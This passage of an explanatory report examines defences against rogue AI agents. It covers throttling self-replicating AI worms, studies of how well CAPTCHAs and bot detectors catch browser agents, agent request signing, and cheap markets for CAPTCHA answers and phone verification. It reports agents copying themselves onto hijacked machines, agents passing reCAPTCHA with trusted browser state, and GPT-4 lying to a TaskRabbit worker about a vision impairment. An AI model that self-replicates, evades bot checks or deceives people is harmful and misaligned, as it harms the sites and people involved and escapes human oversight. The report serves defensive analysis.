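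This may be misleading, since the researchers' agents did not have to search for machines. Suppose that 10,000 machines on the internet were both easy to break into and powerful enough to run the model (an invented number, as nobody has published a good count). A program trying ten random addresses a second would need about 12 hours to find one of them, and a limit of one new address a second would increase that to five days. A throttle could therefore greatly slow an agent that searched at random, but it would do very little against one that had another way to find suitable machines.

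An agent that carries its own model has to send a lot of data to its target. The larger Qwen model is 119 gigabytes, more than 300 million times the size of Slammer, and takes about 16 minutes to send at a billion bits per second. If a hosting company capped a server's outgoing traffic at a tenth of that speed, the transfer would take more than two and a half hours, longer than any of Palisade's complete copies took. A cap on the volume of data may therefore slow such an agent much more than a cap on the number of requests, although it would also slow customers who move large files for ordinary reasons.

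The agent may not have to send the model. In a minority of successful runs, Palisade's agents downloaded the weights from Hugging Face, a public model library, though nobody had suggested it. Hugging Face could limit downloads, but each new copy's request would come from a different address and look like thousands of others.

Limits on data transfer would hardly affect an agent that calls a model hosted elsewhere, because an OpenClaw agent's text files are smaller than the 60-kilobyte Nimda worm. The useful limit for such an agent is on its access to the model.

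Running the model is another obstacle. During the Toronto worm's seven-day experiment, the machines that stood in for GPU servers had no working GPUs, because the researchers didn't have enough. Guan and colleagues tested separately whether the agent could get the model running. They gave it full control of a real GPU machine and asked it to set up the model and start a copy, which it did in 22 of 32 attempts. They write that the worm's spread on real networks would depend partly on how common GPU machines are and how quickly it reaches them.

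### Would an AI worm be slower than Code Red?

Nobody has measured how fast an AI agent would spread on the open internet. Palisade's chain of three copies took 2 hours and 41 minutes, or about 54 minutes per copy. If every copy had kept copying itself at that speed and never run out of easy targets, their number would have doubled every 54 minutes, not much slower than Code Red. But in the main tests, the model in that chain succeeded in only about a third of the attempts it didn't refuse. If each attempt takes an hour whether or not it succeeds, the number of copies would double roughly every two and a half hours. Searching for targets would lengthen that time, perhaps by a lot, though better models would shorten it.

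Zhou and Freeman give the only published estimate for small models on household devices, a "doubling time of days". In their tests, a model with 9 billion parameters got a model running on eight of nine types of hardware. Models of up to 30 billion parameters could do many of the separate steps of replication but made mistakes when combining them. If small models keep improving at their past rate, Zhou and Freeman expect them to complete the whole process in simplified tests by the end of 2026. A real replicator might follow soon after.

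A throttle can shrink the population if it slows copying enough that each copy makes, on average, fewer than one successor before its owner or hosting company removes it. Most Code Red victims took sixteen days to fix the flaw that let the worm in, according to Moore, Shannon and colleagues. At the worm's early rate, a machine infected for all sixteen days could have infected more than 400 others, so a throttle would have had to cut the worm's speed by over 99.7% to make it die out.

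Suppose a replicator doubles every three days, which is one reading of "days". If each copy lasts ten days on average before someone removes it, it makes about 2.3 successors in that time, and a rate limit that cut the copying speed by 60% would be enough to make the replicator die out. If infected devices go unnoticed for 100 days, which seems quite possible for an old television box, the limit would have to cut the copying speed by about 96%.

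These figures come from simple arithmetic on uncertain inputs, and they depend on the limit acting on the step that determines how fast the replicator spreads. If a device's cheap processor takes days to work out each break-in, capping the device's network traffic may make no difference.

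## Can CAPTCHAs and bot management tell an AI agent from a person?

Websites can often tell an AI agent from a person, but more by how it uses a browser than by whether it can solve a puzzle. The best results come from small tests of agents that did not try to hide. Telling a rogue agent from one that is shopping for its user is much harder, and these tests mostly do not cover it.

### From puzzles to scores

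CAPTCHA stands for Completely Automated Public Turing test to tell Computers and Humans Apart. As Rijo explains in *Explaining CAPTCHA* (2026), its premise was economic. A task that is easy for a person but hard for software adds a cost to every account that a program registers and every page it copies.

Most websites get their challenges from a specialist company. The web page loads the company's script, which shows the challenge in the visitor's browser. If the visitor passes, the company issues a token, a string of characters that the browser submits with the form. The website then asks the company whether the token is valid. The token doesn't show who solved the challenge, so a business can solve challenges and sell the answers.

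Puzzles also drive customers away. Ousat, Turkmen and colleagues (2026), in *Broken Gates*, give this as a main reason why companies have moved towards risk scoring. A score can draw on four kinds of evidence:

- The browser's fingerprint, meaning the details it reveals about itself and the computer, such as screen size, fonts and number of processor cores.
- The history of the visitor's account, if they are signed in to one.
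- The reputation of the internet address.
- Behaviour on the page, such as mouse movements, typing and timing.

Google's reCAPTCHA v3 turns such evidence into a score between 0 and 1, with higher scores for visitors that look more trustworthy. The default threshold is 0.5. A website can raise it to stop more bots, but this will also stop more people. It can also respond to a low score by asking for further proof of identity. Google doesn't disclose how it weighs the evidence.

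Other products fall in between. The older reCAPTCHA v2 runs a background check and shows a grid of pictures only if the result is unclear. Cloudflare's Turnstile checks the browser and may show a box to tick, but has no puzzle. The fourth widely used product, hCaptcha, relies more on visible puzzles.

Ousat and colleagues loaded the front pages of 350,174 popular websites and found at least one of these four products on 35,786, or about one in ten. Two thirds of those sites used reCAPTCHA v3. The true share of protected sites must be higher, because many sites put these checks only on their login and sign-up pages. But whole categories of intrusion don't involve pages with such checks. CARBONATO, the botnet that installs AI agents on hijacked servers, got in through control interfaces that had no password or CAPTCHA.

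### Can current models solve the puzzles?

*HLL* (Song, Su and colleagues, 2026) tested eight AI models on ten kinds of puzzle, including distorted text, sliders that have to line up with a gap, and scrambled tiles. Each model looked at the page, clicked or dragged something, saw the result, and continued until it submitted an answer or ran out of time. The table shows the average success rates of the five strongest models.

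| Model | Plain page | Cluttered page | Harder puzzles | Answer and solving process both checked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90% | 79% | 62% | 24% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 74% | 66% | 24% | 45% |
| GPT-5.4 | 70% | 70% | 37% | 26% |
| Grok 4 | 58% | 49% | 9% | 11% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 35% | 26% | 6% | 5% |

The last column comes from a version of the test that recorded each click and drag, and rejected a correct answer if the movements didn't fit the way the puzzle should be solved. It covers eight of the ten puzzle types. On those eight, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 88% when only the answer counted, so it usually got the right answer but with movements that the checks rejected.

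This suggests that websites should check how a visitor solves a puzzle as well as whether they solve it. However, Song and colleagues wrote their own rules for what counts as a valid process, and they don't claim to reproduce a commercial system. A company that can't risk annoying its customers might need more lenient rules.

An agent that passes 24% of the time will probably get through within three attempts, so the puzzle needs a limit on retries to be of much use.

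The best models would probably score higher now, because Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 date from early 2026 and their makers have released much stronger models since. But general ability doesn't guarantee success at puzzles. *Are AIs Still Struggling with CAPTCHAs?* (Schneier, 2026) quotes an account of one of Anthropic's most powerful models hesitating over a simple picture test until the test timed out.

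### Solving services against scores

Ousat and colleagues at Florida International University tested the four products on seven live websites of their own. They protected a login form on each site with one product in one configuration, and left the sites online for more than eight months so that the scoring systems could adapt to them. Then they tried to get past the checks with seven commercial solving services, which charge at most half a cent per answer, and eight AI browser agents.

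Each service made 100 attempts at every type of check it supported. The researchers sent each token to the company behind the product to confirm whether the attempt had succeeded, rather than relying on the service's own report.

| Product | Services that support it | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| hCaptcha, easy puzzles | 2 of 7 | 100% |
| hCaptcha, hard puzzles | 2 of 7 | 58% and 100% |
| reCAPTCHA v2 | 7 of 7 | 100% |
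| Cloudflare Turnstile | 6 of 7 | 100% |
| reCAPTCHA v3 | 7 of 7 | 0% to 63%, average 23% |

The solving services never failed a check they supported, except for reCAPTCHA v3 and, in one service's case, hCaptcha's hard puzzles. Three of the seven never scored above 0.5 on reCAPTCHA v3. Removing the puzzle isn't enough to defeat the services, since Turnstile, like reCAPTCHA v3, has no puzzle, and all six services that support it passed every time. The researchers think reCAPTCHA v3 held up better because it scores the whole session, and a token made on a solving service's computers carries little of the history that the score depends on.

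### Eight agents, judged on their browsers

An AI agent controls its own browser session, so it might supply what a CAPTCHA-solving service can't. Ousat and colleagues first tested six unmodified agents, asking each to log in to every test site 20 times.

| Agent | Where it runs | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Browser-Use | Its maker's cloud | Passed hCaptcha and reCAPTCHA v2 checks with the help of a built-in solver; also passed Turnstile |
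| Skyvern | Its maker's cloud | Passed hCaptcha and reCAPTCHA v2 checks with the help of a built-in solver; ticked Turnstile's box in almost every run |
| NanoBrowser | An extension in the user's browser | Passed Turnstile and the invisible version of reCAPTCHA v2; the only agent to pass reCAPTCHA v3 consistently |
| BrowserOS | Its own browser | Often found the puzzle but failed to complete it |
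| Manus | Its maker's cloud | Never passed any of the checks |
| Comet | Its own browser | Declined to fill in the login forms |

Comet, made by the AI company Perplexity, cited concerns about getting around a login, so its result reflects a safety policy and doesn't show what the software could do. The two agents that did well on puzzles had solvers added by their makers, so their success isn't good evidence about the underlying language models.

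To find out what the invisible checks were responding to, the researchers then ran four agents on their own machines (Browser-Use and Skyvern again, plus OpenManus and SeeAct) under different browser and account conditions. With their usual browsers, all four agents scored 0.1 on reCAPTCHA v3 and never got in. With a browser and account state the service already trusted, the same agents scored between 0.7 and 1.0 and got in at least 18 times out of 20. The remaining failures happened because an agent didn't finish the form.

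Ousat and colleagues tried four language models with two of the agents in the trusted condition. Between 55% and 99% of attempts reached the end of the login process, depending on the combination, and all of those scored at least 0.9, whichever model the agent used.

The other invisible checks behaved differently. The invisible version of reCAPTCHA v2 admitted only two of the four agents, even in the trusted condition. Turnstile's decisions depended more on how the agent's software controlled the browser. It admitted Browser-Use from the start but never admitted OpenManus. A website therefore can't assume that two products marketed as bot detectors measure the same thing.

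The most worrying result for defenders is that different agents could reuse the trusted state, and against more than one product. An attacker would therefore need to obtain it only once, instead of at every attempt. This undermines CAPTCHAs, which are meant to deter abuse by adding work or expense to each attempt. The researchers recommend tying trust to a particular device or account so that it can't be transferred, and treating a solved challenge as only weak evidence that a person is there.

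These results come from a handful of test sites and desktop versions of Chrome, and Google's scoring may vary over time and between sites. Google has since merged both versions of reCAPTCHA into a broader product, although Ousat and colleagues write that the checking process they studied remains in place.

A rogue agent newly started on a rented server would probably have little of this trust, so a site with reCAPTCHA v3 might well stop it at the login page. An agent that someone runs in their own browser is harder to stop if it strays from its task. It starts with that person's good standing, and its score would not necessarily change when its behaviour does.

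### How agents move, type and scroll

If a browser's history can mislead a website, a visitor's behaviour on the page may be better evidence. For *FP-Agent*, Wang, Shafiq and Vekaria (2026) built a website where visitors could book a flight, shop and reply to a forum post. They ran seven agents on it about 1,000 times each: OpenAI's Atlas Agent and ChatGPT Agent, Anthropic's Claude for Chrome, and Comet, Manus, Browser Use and Skyvern. They also recruited 56 students at the University of California, Davis, whose visits produced 546 recordings.

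The researchers extracted 418 features of the browser and 50 of the visitor's behaviour from each recording. They trained a program on 80% of the recordings to recognise people and each of the seven agents, then tested it on the rest. They measured its accuracy with the F1 score, which equals 1 when the program makes no errors and falls when it misses cases or makes false identifications.

Browser features alone gave an F1 score of 0.82, behaviour alone gave 0.999, and the two together gave a perfect score. Atlas Agent, Browser Use and Claude, which all run on the user's own computer, produced the same fingerprint on a Mac.

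The agents behaved in clearly different ways from the students. Every agent's mouse pointer jumped straight to where it was about to click, whereas a person's traces a path across the screen. Several agents pasted or inserted whole blocks of text, and the agents that typed did so far faster and more evenly than the students. The agents also tended to scroll in sudden jumps.

The near-perfect scores depend on the test tasks being similar to the training tasks. When Wang and colleagues trained the program on two of the tasks and tested it on the third, the F1 score fell to between 0.63 and 0.80 with behaviour alone, but stayed at 0.93 or above with browser and behaviour features together. They also didn't design the program to identify agents it had never seen, but a website would face an unfamiliar agent if a new one went rogue.

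Detection also takes time. Accuracy levelled off after about one minute of activity with both kinds of feature, and after about three minutes with behaviour alone. A website could still act in the middle of a long session, but an agent that makes one request and leaves would give it almost nothing to analyse. An agent that sends requests from a command line would also give it almost nothing, although the site can detect that there is no browser.

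Wang and colleagues also switched on the two settings for blocking AI bots in Cloudflare's free bot management. Manus failed to complete the tasks, but the other six agents got through. Manus is in Cloudflare's directory of verified bots, so Cloudflare probably recognised it because it identifies itself. Cloudflare's paid products may do better, but many small websites use the free one.

### Three boxes instead of two

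*What Does It Take to Detect an AI Agent?* (Choudhary, Skhab et al., 2026) suggests a reason why conventional detectors miss agents. Most detectors have only two categories, human and bot, and agents don't resemble the bots used to train them. The researchers, mainly at the Technical University of Munich, trained four types of detector on people and conventional bots, then tested them on 1,025 sessions in which Claude operated a browser. Three of the four classified between 30% and 39% of the agent sessions as human. The fourth caught every agent session, but it relied on features that the researchers consider brittle.

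When Choudhary and colleagues added a third category for agents and retrained three types of detector, all three identified every agent session correctly in all ten repetitions. Detection still worked when the researchers made the agents' pointer movements look more human. The detectors were recognising the automation software that passed Claude's commands to the browser, rather than anything about how an AI reasons.

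These results are encouraging, but they cover only one model and one type of automation software, and the researchers generated the conventional bots artificially. The human data came from people solving CAPTCHAs, while the agents filled in forms, read pages and did other tasks. This difference in tasks might explain some of the perfect separation.

In *CAPTCHAs can still detect AI agents*, Agrawal, Rmus and Hardy argue more broadly that AI systems now match people's answers on many tasks but reach them by measurably different processes. If so, detection could keep working even when agents can solve the puzzles. Song and colleagues' results fit this argument. But researchers have so far measured these differences in agents whose makers had little reason to remove them, and Wang and colleagues expect agents to become more human-like.

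### Tests by companies that sell detectors

Roundtable sells a bot detection product called Proof of Human. Its paper *Benchmarking Bot Detection Systems Against Modern AI Agents* compares the product with four competitors on five tasks, such as signing up for an account and writing a review, using 150 bot sessions per product. Detection rates ranged from 33% to 87%. Proof of Human had the highest rate, followed by reCAPTCHA v3 and hCaptcha, then FingerprintJS Pro and Turnstile.

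Roundtable attributes the gap to behavioural analysis. The three leading products analyse what visitors do as well as their devices, while the other two rely mainly on the device and network. This agrees with the findings of Wang and colleagues, who had no product to sell.

However, only a third of the sessions behind the 87% figure came from AI agents. The rest came from simple scripts and browser automation tools, some of which also used AI. Roundtable ran the bots in their default configurations. It also counted hCaptcha as having caught a bot whenever a puzzle appeared and the agent didn't solve it, even if the agent had refused to try, as many did. Most importantly, Roundtable didn't measure how often the products mistook people for bots, so a product that flagged every visitor would have scored 100%.

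A test by another vendor, Resemble AI, gave much lower figures for its competitors. Rijo (2026), in *Bot tools caught 3.1% to 14.8% of disguised AI agents*, reports that six existing tools caught very few of the agents, while Resemble AI's own detector flagged at least 98.8%. Roundtable's own product also won its test by a wide margin. Resemble AI didn't give the number of sessions or an error rate for human visitors, so its figures are hard to interpret. The agents' disguises may explain part of the difference from Roundtable's results.

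### Why permitted agents make the task harder

Even if a website could detect every AI agent, it would no longer know which visitors to block. Worley (2026), in *The Bot-or-Human Question Has Stopped Working*, writes that for two decades websites let people in and stopped bots, but that customers now send agents to shop for them. In January 2026, for example, Google gave paying subscribers in the United States an agent in Chrome that carries out tasks on web pages. Worley is an executive at the fraud-prevention company SEON and has a product to promote, but a shop that blocks every agent does turn away paying customers.

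Zhen and Hamilton (2025), who work at Google, compare two scenarios in *Enabling a safe agentic web with reCAPTCHA*. When a popular product goes on sale, 10,000 customers might each send an agent to buy one, or a single ticket tout or reseller might send 10,000 agents to buy them all. Zhen and Hamilton point out that a conventional security system would detect the same attack in both cases. They propose solving this by analysing what agents do over time and who is behind them.

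Wang and colleagues cite industry estimates that bots of all kinds produced 51% of web traffic in 2024, and that AI bots produced 8.7% of traffic to web pages in 2025. Most of the bots in the first figure have nothing to do with AI. The second figure includes programs that collect pages for search engines or to train models, so it overstates how much traffic comes from agents that browse on someone's behalf.

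A person and an AI agent may also share a single visit. *Unveiling good and bad behaviors on the Agentic Internet*, by Lee and Elmore of Cloudflare, describes sessions in which a person browses a shop, hands over to an agent for the checkout, and then takes control again. Cloudflare's Precursor system analyses behaviour throughout a visit instead of checking once. In one 24-hour period in 2026, it made 206 million assessments across about 73,000 websites and other web properties. Lee and Elmore report that suspicious behaviour often begins partway through a session, when a single check at the start would already have let the visitor in.

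This kind of monitoring should work better than a CAPTCHA against rogue agents, because an agent may behave normally until it runs into an obstacle. But a change from human to automated behaviour proves only that an agent has taken over, so the website still has to work out whether the person asked the agent to.

### Why most alarms would be false

Rogue agents are also rare, which is a problem even for a good detector. Suppose a website receives one million visits, 100 of them from rogue agents. Its detector catches 87% of the rogue agents, the best rate in Roundtable's test, and wrongly flags 1% of all other visits. The 1% is an assumption, since Roundtable didn't measure false alarms.

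The detector would catch 87 of the 100 rogue visits, but it would also flag 1% of the other 999,900, which is 9,999 visits. About one in 116 of the website's 10,086 alarms would be correct. Checking them all at one minute each would take 168 hours, or more than four working weeks.

The table shows the results under different assumptions. In the last row, 10,000 of the million visits come from permitted agents, and the detector flags 87% of these too because it can't distinguish them from rogue ones.

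| Situation | Right alarms | False alarms | Share that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 87% detection, 1% false alarms | 87 | 9,999 | 0.9% |
| 100% detection, 1% false alarms | 100 | 9,999 | 1.0% |
| 87% detection, 0.1% false alarms | 87 | 1,000 | 8% |
| 87% detection, 0.01% false alarms | 87 | 100 | 47% |
| 1% false alarms for people, plus 10,000 permitted agents | 87 | 18,599 | 0.5% |

Catching every rogue agent would hardly improve the share of alarms that are correct. Reducing false alarms matters far more. The false-alarm rate would have to fall to about one in 10,000 for even half the alarms to be correct.

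None of the academic tests could establish that the false-alarm rate is below one in 10,000. Wang and colleagues tested their program on roughly 109 recordings of people. Even if it made no mistakes, the false-alarm rate could still be nearly 3%, at 95% confidence. Researchers would need about 30,000 human sessions without a single error to show that the rate is below one in 10,000. Companies such as Cloudflare and Google have enough traffic to try this, but they would also need a way to know which visitors were people.

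The calculation treats each visit separately, which is too pessimistic when an agent keeps returning to the same site. The stray agents of 2026 sometimes returned thousands of times, and an investigator who confirms one such visit can look for others like it. If an agent visited many sites once each, none of them would have other visits to find.

### Slowing visitors without being sure

A website can also show flagged visitors a puzzle instead of blocking them. Most of the people among the 10,086 flagged visitors would then get through after a short delay. Judging by the results above, some agents would get through too.

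Lee and Elmore describe several measures that Cloudflare planned to introduce in late 2026. One randomly varies the response to suspected bots, which makes it harder for their developers to learn what triggered a block. Another sends unauthorised bots into an endless series of AI-generated pages, where they waste time and computing power. A third puts legitimate agents in a queue, which limits how fast they can use a site without refusing them access.

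A queue seems the most useful of these measures against an agent of unknown intent, because a mistake only delays an innocent visitor. The endless pages might work well against an agent that pays for every step its model takes. But they could also trap a permitted agent and run up its owner's bill, so a site would need to be fairly confident that an agent isn't permitted before using them. Lee and Elmore give no results for any of the measures.

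Google, by contrast, is moving towards stronger proof. Zhen and Hamilton describe a challenge in which visitors scan a code with their own phone to show that a person with a physical device is present. This follows Ousat and colleagues' recommendation to tie trust to something that is hard to transfer. It also brings back the interruption that risk scoring avoided.

### Agents that identify themselves

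Websites would have to guess less if legitimate agents identified themselves. Many bots already give a name in their requests, but any program can copy it. Web Bot Auth, a proposal at the Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops internet standards, makes a bot's identity much harder to fake.

The operator of an agent creates a pair of linked cryptographic keys, keeps one private and registers the other publicly. The agent uses the private key to sign part of each request, and the website uses the public key to check the signature, which only someone with the private key could have made. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025) calls this a "passport for agents" and notes that it works whatever internet address the request comes from.

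Cloudflare accepts such signatures through a programme called Signed agents, and also keeps a list of verified bots. Lee and Elmore write that a verified operator must declare its bots honestly and not abuse the trust it has earned. Cloudflare can withdraw verified status from operators that misbehave. Google is building support for Web Bot Auth into its controls.

A valid signature doesn't prove that an AI model is involved. *Proof-of-Agentness* (2026) points out that an ordinary script can use an authenticated agent's identity. The signature also doesn't show that the agent is doing what its user asked. If an honest company's agent misbehaves, its requests may still carry the company's valid signature.

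The larger limitation is that signing is voluntary. According to Wang and colleagues, four of the seven agents they tested (Atlas Agent, Browser Use, Comet and Skyvern) don't sign, and the other three can choose when to. At present, a missing signature is very weak evidence that an agent is rogue. An open-weight agent running on hijacked machines would have no operator to register a key.

Wider adoption of request signing could help indirectly. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* describes a possible two-tier web in which identified agents get access and anonymous ones face restrictions. If all 10,000 permitted agents in the example above signed their requests, the website could stop flagging them and concentrate on unsigned requests. It would still raise false alarms about people, and it would still be tempted to shut out small developers and researchers who hadn't registered.

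Signatures might be most useful for finding out whom to contact. When OpenAI's agents edited the dormant German wiki, nearly all their IP addresses led only to Microsoft, the cloud host. A signature would have identified OpenAI, but OpenAI would have had to set up its test systems to sign requests to the open internet, including requests it never meant them to send.

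## What can be bought from people who solve challenges and verify accounts?

Automated systems can buy most of the human help they need to get past a sign-up page, and most of it is cheap. A CAPTCHA answer costs a fraction of a cent, and a phone verification usually costs less than a dollar. Other sellers offer ready-made accounts. Since early 2026, AI agents have also been able to hire people for errands through an online marketplace. The price may be less of an obstacle for a rogue agent than finding a way to pay.

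### A thousand answers for a dollar

*Re: CAPTCHAs* (Motoyama, Levchenko and colleagues, 2010) was the first detailed economic study of the CAPTCHA-solving business. Over about five months, the researchers bought answers from eight services, sending each one a CAPTCHA from a popular website every five minutes. They also signed up as workers at two of the job sites that supply workers to such services, and interviewed the owner of one service, whom they call Mr. E. They never used the answers they bought. When a job site gave them a CAPTCHA to solve, they paid the same business to solve it.

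The eight CAPTCHA-solving services charged between $1 and $20 per thousand answers. The median answer took 14 seconds, and at seven of the services 86% to 89% of answers were correct. The service with the most capacity solved at least 27 CAPTCHAs a second, which implied that it had at least 400 to 500 workers available.

Almost anyone can solve CAPTCHAs, so recruiters went wherever labour was cheapest. Advertised pay per thousand CAPTCHAs fell from as much as $10 in 2007 to about $0.75 in 2010, and some workers earned only $0.50. At 10 to 13 seconds per CAPTCHA, $0.75 per thousand comes to 21 to 27 cents an hour. The 100 best-paid workers at one job site averaged $106 a month before the site cut its bonuses in December 2009, and $47 a month afterwards.

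To find out where the workers lived, the researchers made CAPTCHAs that spelled out digits in 21 languages, including Klingon as a control. At five of the six services still operating, workers did at least nearly as well in Chinese as in English. The researchers also used a CAPTCHA to ask workers for the current time, and 78% of the usable answers matched China's time zone. Mr. E said he hired in China, India, Bangladesh and Vietnam.

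Software couldn't compete with wages this low. Mr. E had tried automated solving and called it "a big waste of time." Motoyama and colleagues calculated that a $10,000 program with 30% accuracy would have to attempt more than 65 million CAPTCHAs before it became cheaper than paying workers $0.50 per thousand solved, and websites could change their puzzles long before then.

### Software catches up with the workers

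Jin, Huang and colleagues (2023), in *How Secure is Your Website?*, tested five puzzle-solving services, which charged between $0.40 and $3.99 per thousand puzzles, depending on the type. Four advertised human workers, and the fifth advertised that it used only AI. The AI service was the cheapest for every type of puzzle and the fastest for most, and it solved most types more than 80% of the time. It failed completely on one product's puzzles, but so did two of the services that advertised human workers.

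Jin and colleagues are convinced that the fifth service runs entirely on software, which they inferred from its speed, consistency and price. This seems likely, because busy periods and workers' sleep affect human services. One human service had far fewer workers on duty between 18:00 and midnight UTC, when much of south-east Asia is asleep.

The seven services that Ousat and colleagues tested in 2026 listed prices from $0.10 to $5.00 per thousand challenges. The lowest price is a tenth of the lowest price in 2010, even before adjusting for inflation, though several popular services still charge $1 to $3. The 2010 calculation assumed that a programmer had to write a new solver for each type of puzzle. A general-purpose AI model can attempt puzzles that nobody prepared it for, so changing the puzzle probably protects websites less than it used to.

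### How large is the trade?

*Demystifying the Underground Ecosystem of Account Registration Bots* (Gao, Xu and colleagues, 2022) examined 100 programs that register fake accounts automatically. Almost all relied on three kinds of service, which supply CAPTCHA answers, phone verification and substitute internet addresses. Together, these services cost between 1.7 and 45 cents per account.

Gao and colleagues estimated the size of the market at between $4.8 million and $128.1 million a year by multiplying that cost by the number of accounts. They counted about 310,000 new phone numbers a day across 26 phone-verification services, and estimated that buyers used each number for 2.5 accounts.

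Ousat and colleagues cite this range when discussing solving services, but it covers the whole trade in fake registrations. On the same inputs, CAPTCHA answers alone would account for $0.4 million to $85 million. That range is too wide to be very useful. The figure of 2.5 accounts per number also came from a sample of only 100 numbers. Gao and colleagues consider their total conservative because they couldn't cover every seller. The total also excludes CAPTCHA answers bought for other purposes, such as copying websites.

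In the low estimate, phone verification makes up 87% of the cost of a fake account and the CAPTCHA answer only 9%.

### What a phone number costs

Many platforms text a code to a new user's phone and ask the user to type it in. Sellers of phone verification keep large banks of SIM cards, receive the code on one of them and pass it to the customer. *Mapping the online manipulation economy* (2025), a study in *Science* led by Anton Dek and Jon Roozenbeek of the University of Cambridge, tracked what this costs for more than 500 platforms in 197 countries. The researchers identified 17 sellers and collected daily prices from several of the largest. The University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms* (2025) gives these averages for the year to July 2025:

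| Country | Average price | Platform | Average price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | $4.93 | WhatsApp | $1.02 |
| Australia | $3.24 | Telegram | $0.89 |
| United States | $0.26 | Amazon | $0.12 |
| United Kingdom | $0.10 | TikTok, LinkedIn | $0.11 |
| Russia | $0.08 | X, Instagram | $0.10 |

The researchers attribute the high prices in Japan and Australia to the cost of SIM cards and rules that require photo ID. WhatsApp and Telegram accounts are tied to visible phone numbers, so a buyer who wants to pass as a local needs a local number. In the 30 days before 61 national elections, prices rose an average of 15% for WhatsApp and 12% for Telegram. The researchers found no link between elections and prices for Facebook or Instagram, where an account registered in one country can easily be used in another.

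The phone numbers on sale also vary in quality. When the researchers tried to verify American Facebook accounts, one large seller's numbers worked 21% of the time and another's more than 90%. Dek explains that cheap virtual numbers often carry data showing that they belong to a business service, and many platforms have learned to block them. A number on a physical SIM card from an ordinary phone company is much harder to tell from a real customer's. A platform that refuses virtual numbers can therefore make fake accounts more expensive without working out which users are human.

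Roozenbeek called the costs "absolutely trivial" in The Star's *Key barrier to online fraud can be bypassed for pennies, say researchers* (2025). According to the *Methodology* of COTSI, the Cambridge researchers' public price index, sellers offer verifications not only for social media but also for OpenAI, online banks, cryptocurrency exchanges, and cloud companies such as Amazon Web Services. These are among the services a rogue agent would need most, although a bank would probably ask for more than a phone number.

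### Accounts that someone else has set up

Buyers can also buy accounts that are already registered. Gao and colleagues found that the price depends on how influential the website is and how hard it is to register there. Some sellers have to keep their accounts active so that the website doesn't recognise them as fake.

DomainTools' *Account Farmers and Sellers* describes one shop that charges up to €300 for advertising accounts with an established reputation, and another that sells Chinese accounts labelled as having passed the country's real-name identity check. Strict identity checks evidently don't end the trade, but they may make it more expensive. A trusted account can cost thousands of times as much as a single phone verification, which suggests that a good reputation is much harder to produce than a phone number.

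### The worker GPT-4 hired

The best-known case of an AI system paying a person to get past a CAPTCHA comes from a test of GPT-4 that OpenAI described in 2023. Vice reported at the time that, according to the published summary, the model hired a worker through TaskRabbit, an errand-hiring site. When the worker asked if it was a robot, the model claimed to have a vision impairment, and the worker then provided the results.

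The testers arranged much of this, according to their own account, ARC Evals' *The TaskRabbit example*. They told the model that it couldn't solve CAPTCHAs and that its task was to hire someone to open an account for it at a solving service. They gave it a TaskRabbit account, a false name, a phone number, and a debit card with $250 on it. The model had no working browser, so a researcher carried out its commands and described each page in text.

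The worker opened the account within minutes. When the model tried to log in, it faced another CAPTCHA and planned to have a second copy of itself solve it. The researcher replaced this plan with a sentence pointing out that the worker could solve CAPTCHAs. The model then sent the worker a picture of the puzzle and got an answer, but the site showed a second puzzle.

The worker then asked the model whether it was a robot. The model reasoned, "I should not reveal that I am a robot," and invented the vision impairment without anyone suggesting the lie. The worker solved the second puzzle too, but the CAPTCHA had expired by the time the model submitted the answer. The researcher ended the test there, so GPT-4 never logged in.

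The episode is good evidence that a language model would deceive a person to finish a task, but weak evidence that GPT-4 could have organised the purchase by itself. Getting past the CAPTCHA this way cost about $29, enough to buy more than 10,000 answers from a typical solving service.

### Hiring people through a marketplace for agents

AI agents can now hire people without posing as human customers. RentAHuman, a website where agents can post tasks and pay people to do them, opened on 1 February 2026. According to Built In's *At RentAHuman, AI Is the Boss and Humans Are 'Meatworkers'*, typical jobs include deliveries, taking photos and attending events, and the site pays workers in cryptocurrency.

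The supply of workers seems to far exceed demand. JURIST's *A Website Puts Human Labor Up for Rent* (2026) reports that more than 776,000 people had signed up, by the platform's own count. But *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans* (2026) reports just 303 listings in a download of every public listing on 20 February. The homepage advertised 12,049 "total bounties", which the paper suggests was the number of places for workers across all listings since the site opened. *I spent two days gigging at RentAHuman and didn't make a single cent* (2026) is an Ars Technica reporter's account of earning nothing from two days of work through the site that month.

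Not every listing comes from an AI agent. People can post tasks through an ordinary web page, and the site's records distinguish these from requests sent by software. *Measuring Proof Burden in Public Bounty Listings* (YeckehZaare, 2026) examined 981 listings collected at the end of May, all but one from RentAHuman, and found that the platform labelled only some of the requesters as agents or bots. Those labels don't show whether a person told the agent what to post.

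The law on software that hires people is unsettled. JURIST points out that no legal system recognises the software as a person, and that nobody wrote contract or labour law with such an employer in mind. A worker who unknowingly helped a rogue agent might therefore struggle to establish who had hired them.

### A price rather than a wall

Motoyama and colleagues argue that people should judge a CAPTCHA by how much it cuts into an attacker's profit. In the spam campaign they use as an example, each message earned about $0.00001. At $1 per thousand solved CAPTCHAs, a new email account cost a tenth of a cent, so the spammer broke even after 100 messages. If the email company closed the account before then, the spammer lost money.

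A phone check raises that price. At the average American price of $0.26, the same spammer would have to send 26,000 messages from each account to break even, or almost half a million at the Japanese average. The revenue figure is old and comes from one campaign, but the difference is so large that the conclusion would probably hold even with a much better estimate.

This reasoning works best against people who need thousands of accounts. A rogue agent may need only one, and an extra 26 cents is unlikely to matter if the account lets it rent a server. An agent that isn't seeking profit also has no break-even point.

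However, the agent still has to pay, which may be easy for a criminal with a bank card but stops an agent without one. Most of the services in the 2010 study required customers to pay in advance for at least 1,000 answers. The GPT-4 test got as far as it did partly because the testers supplied a debit card, and Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 failed to pay for a phone number in a 2026 test. If an agent has no way to pay, a price of one cent can stop it as effectively as a price of $100. This protection disappears once the agent obtains cryptocurrency that a seller accepts, or steals a card or an existing account.

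Some sellers also screen their customers. Two of the services in the 2010 study required an invitation code, and one asked visitors to type the name of the Russian prime minister in Cyrillic. In the GPT-4 test, the solving service's own CAPTCHAs kept the model out.

### What pressure on the sellers has achieved

Legal action against individual sellers hasn't ended the solving business. Motoyama and colleagues mention that Ticketmaster won a default judgment against a company that sold software for bypassing Ticketmaster's CAPTCHA. Years later, Weng and colleagues' *Towards understanding the security of modern image captchas and underground captcha-solving services* (2019) still identified 152 solving services. The judgment may still have slowed the market's growth.

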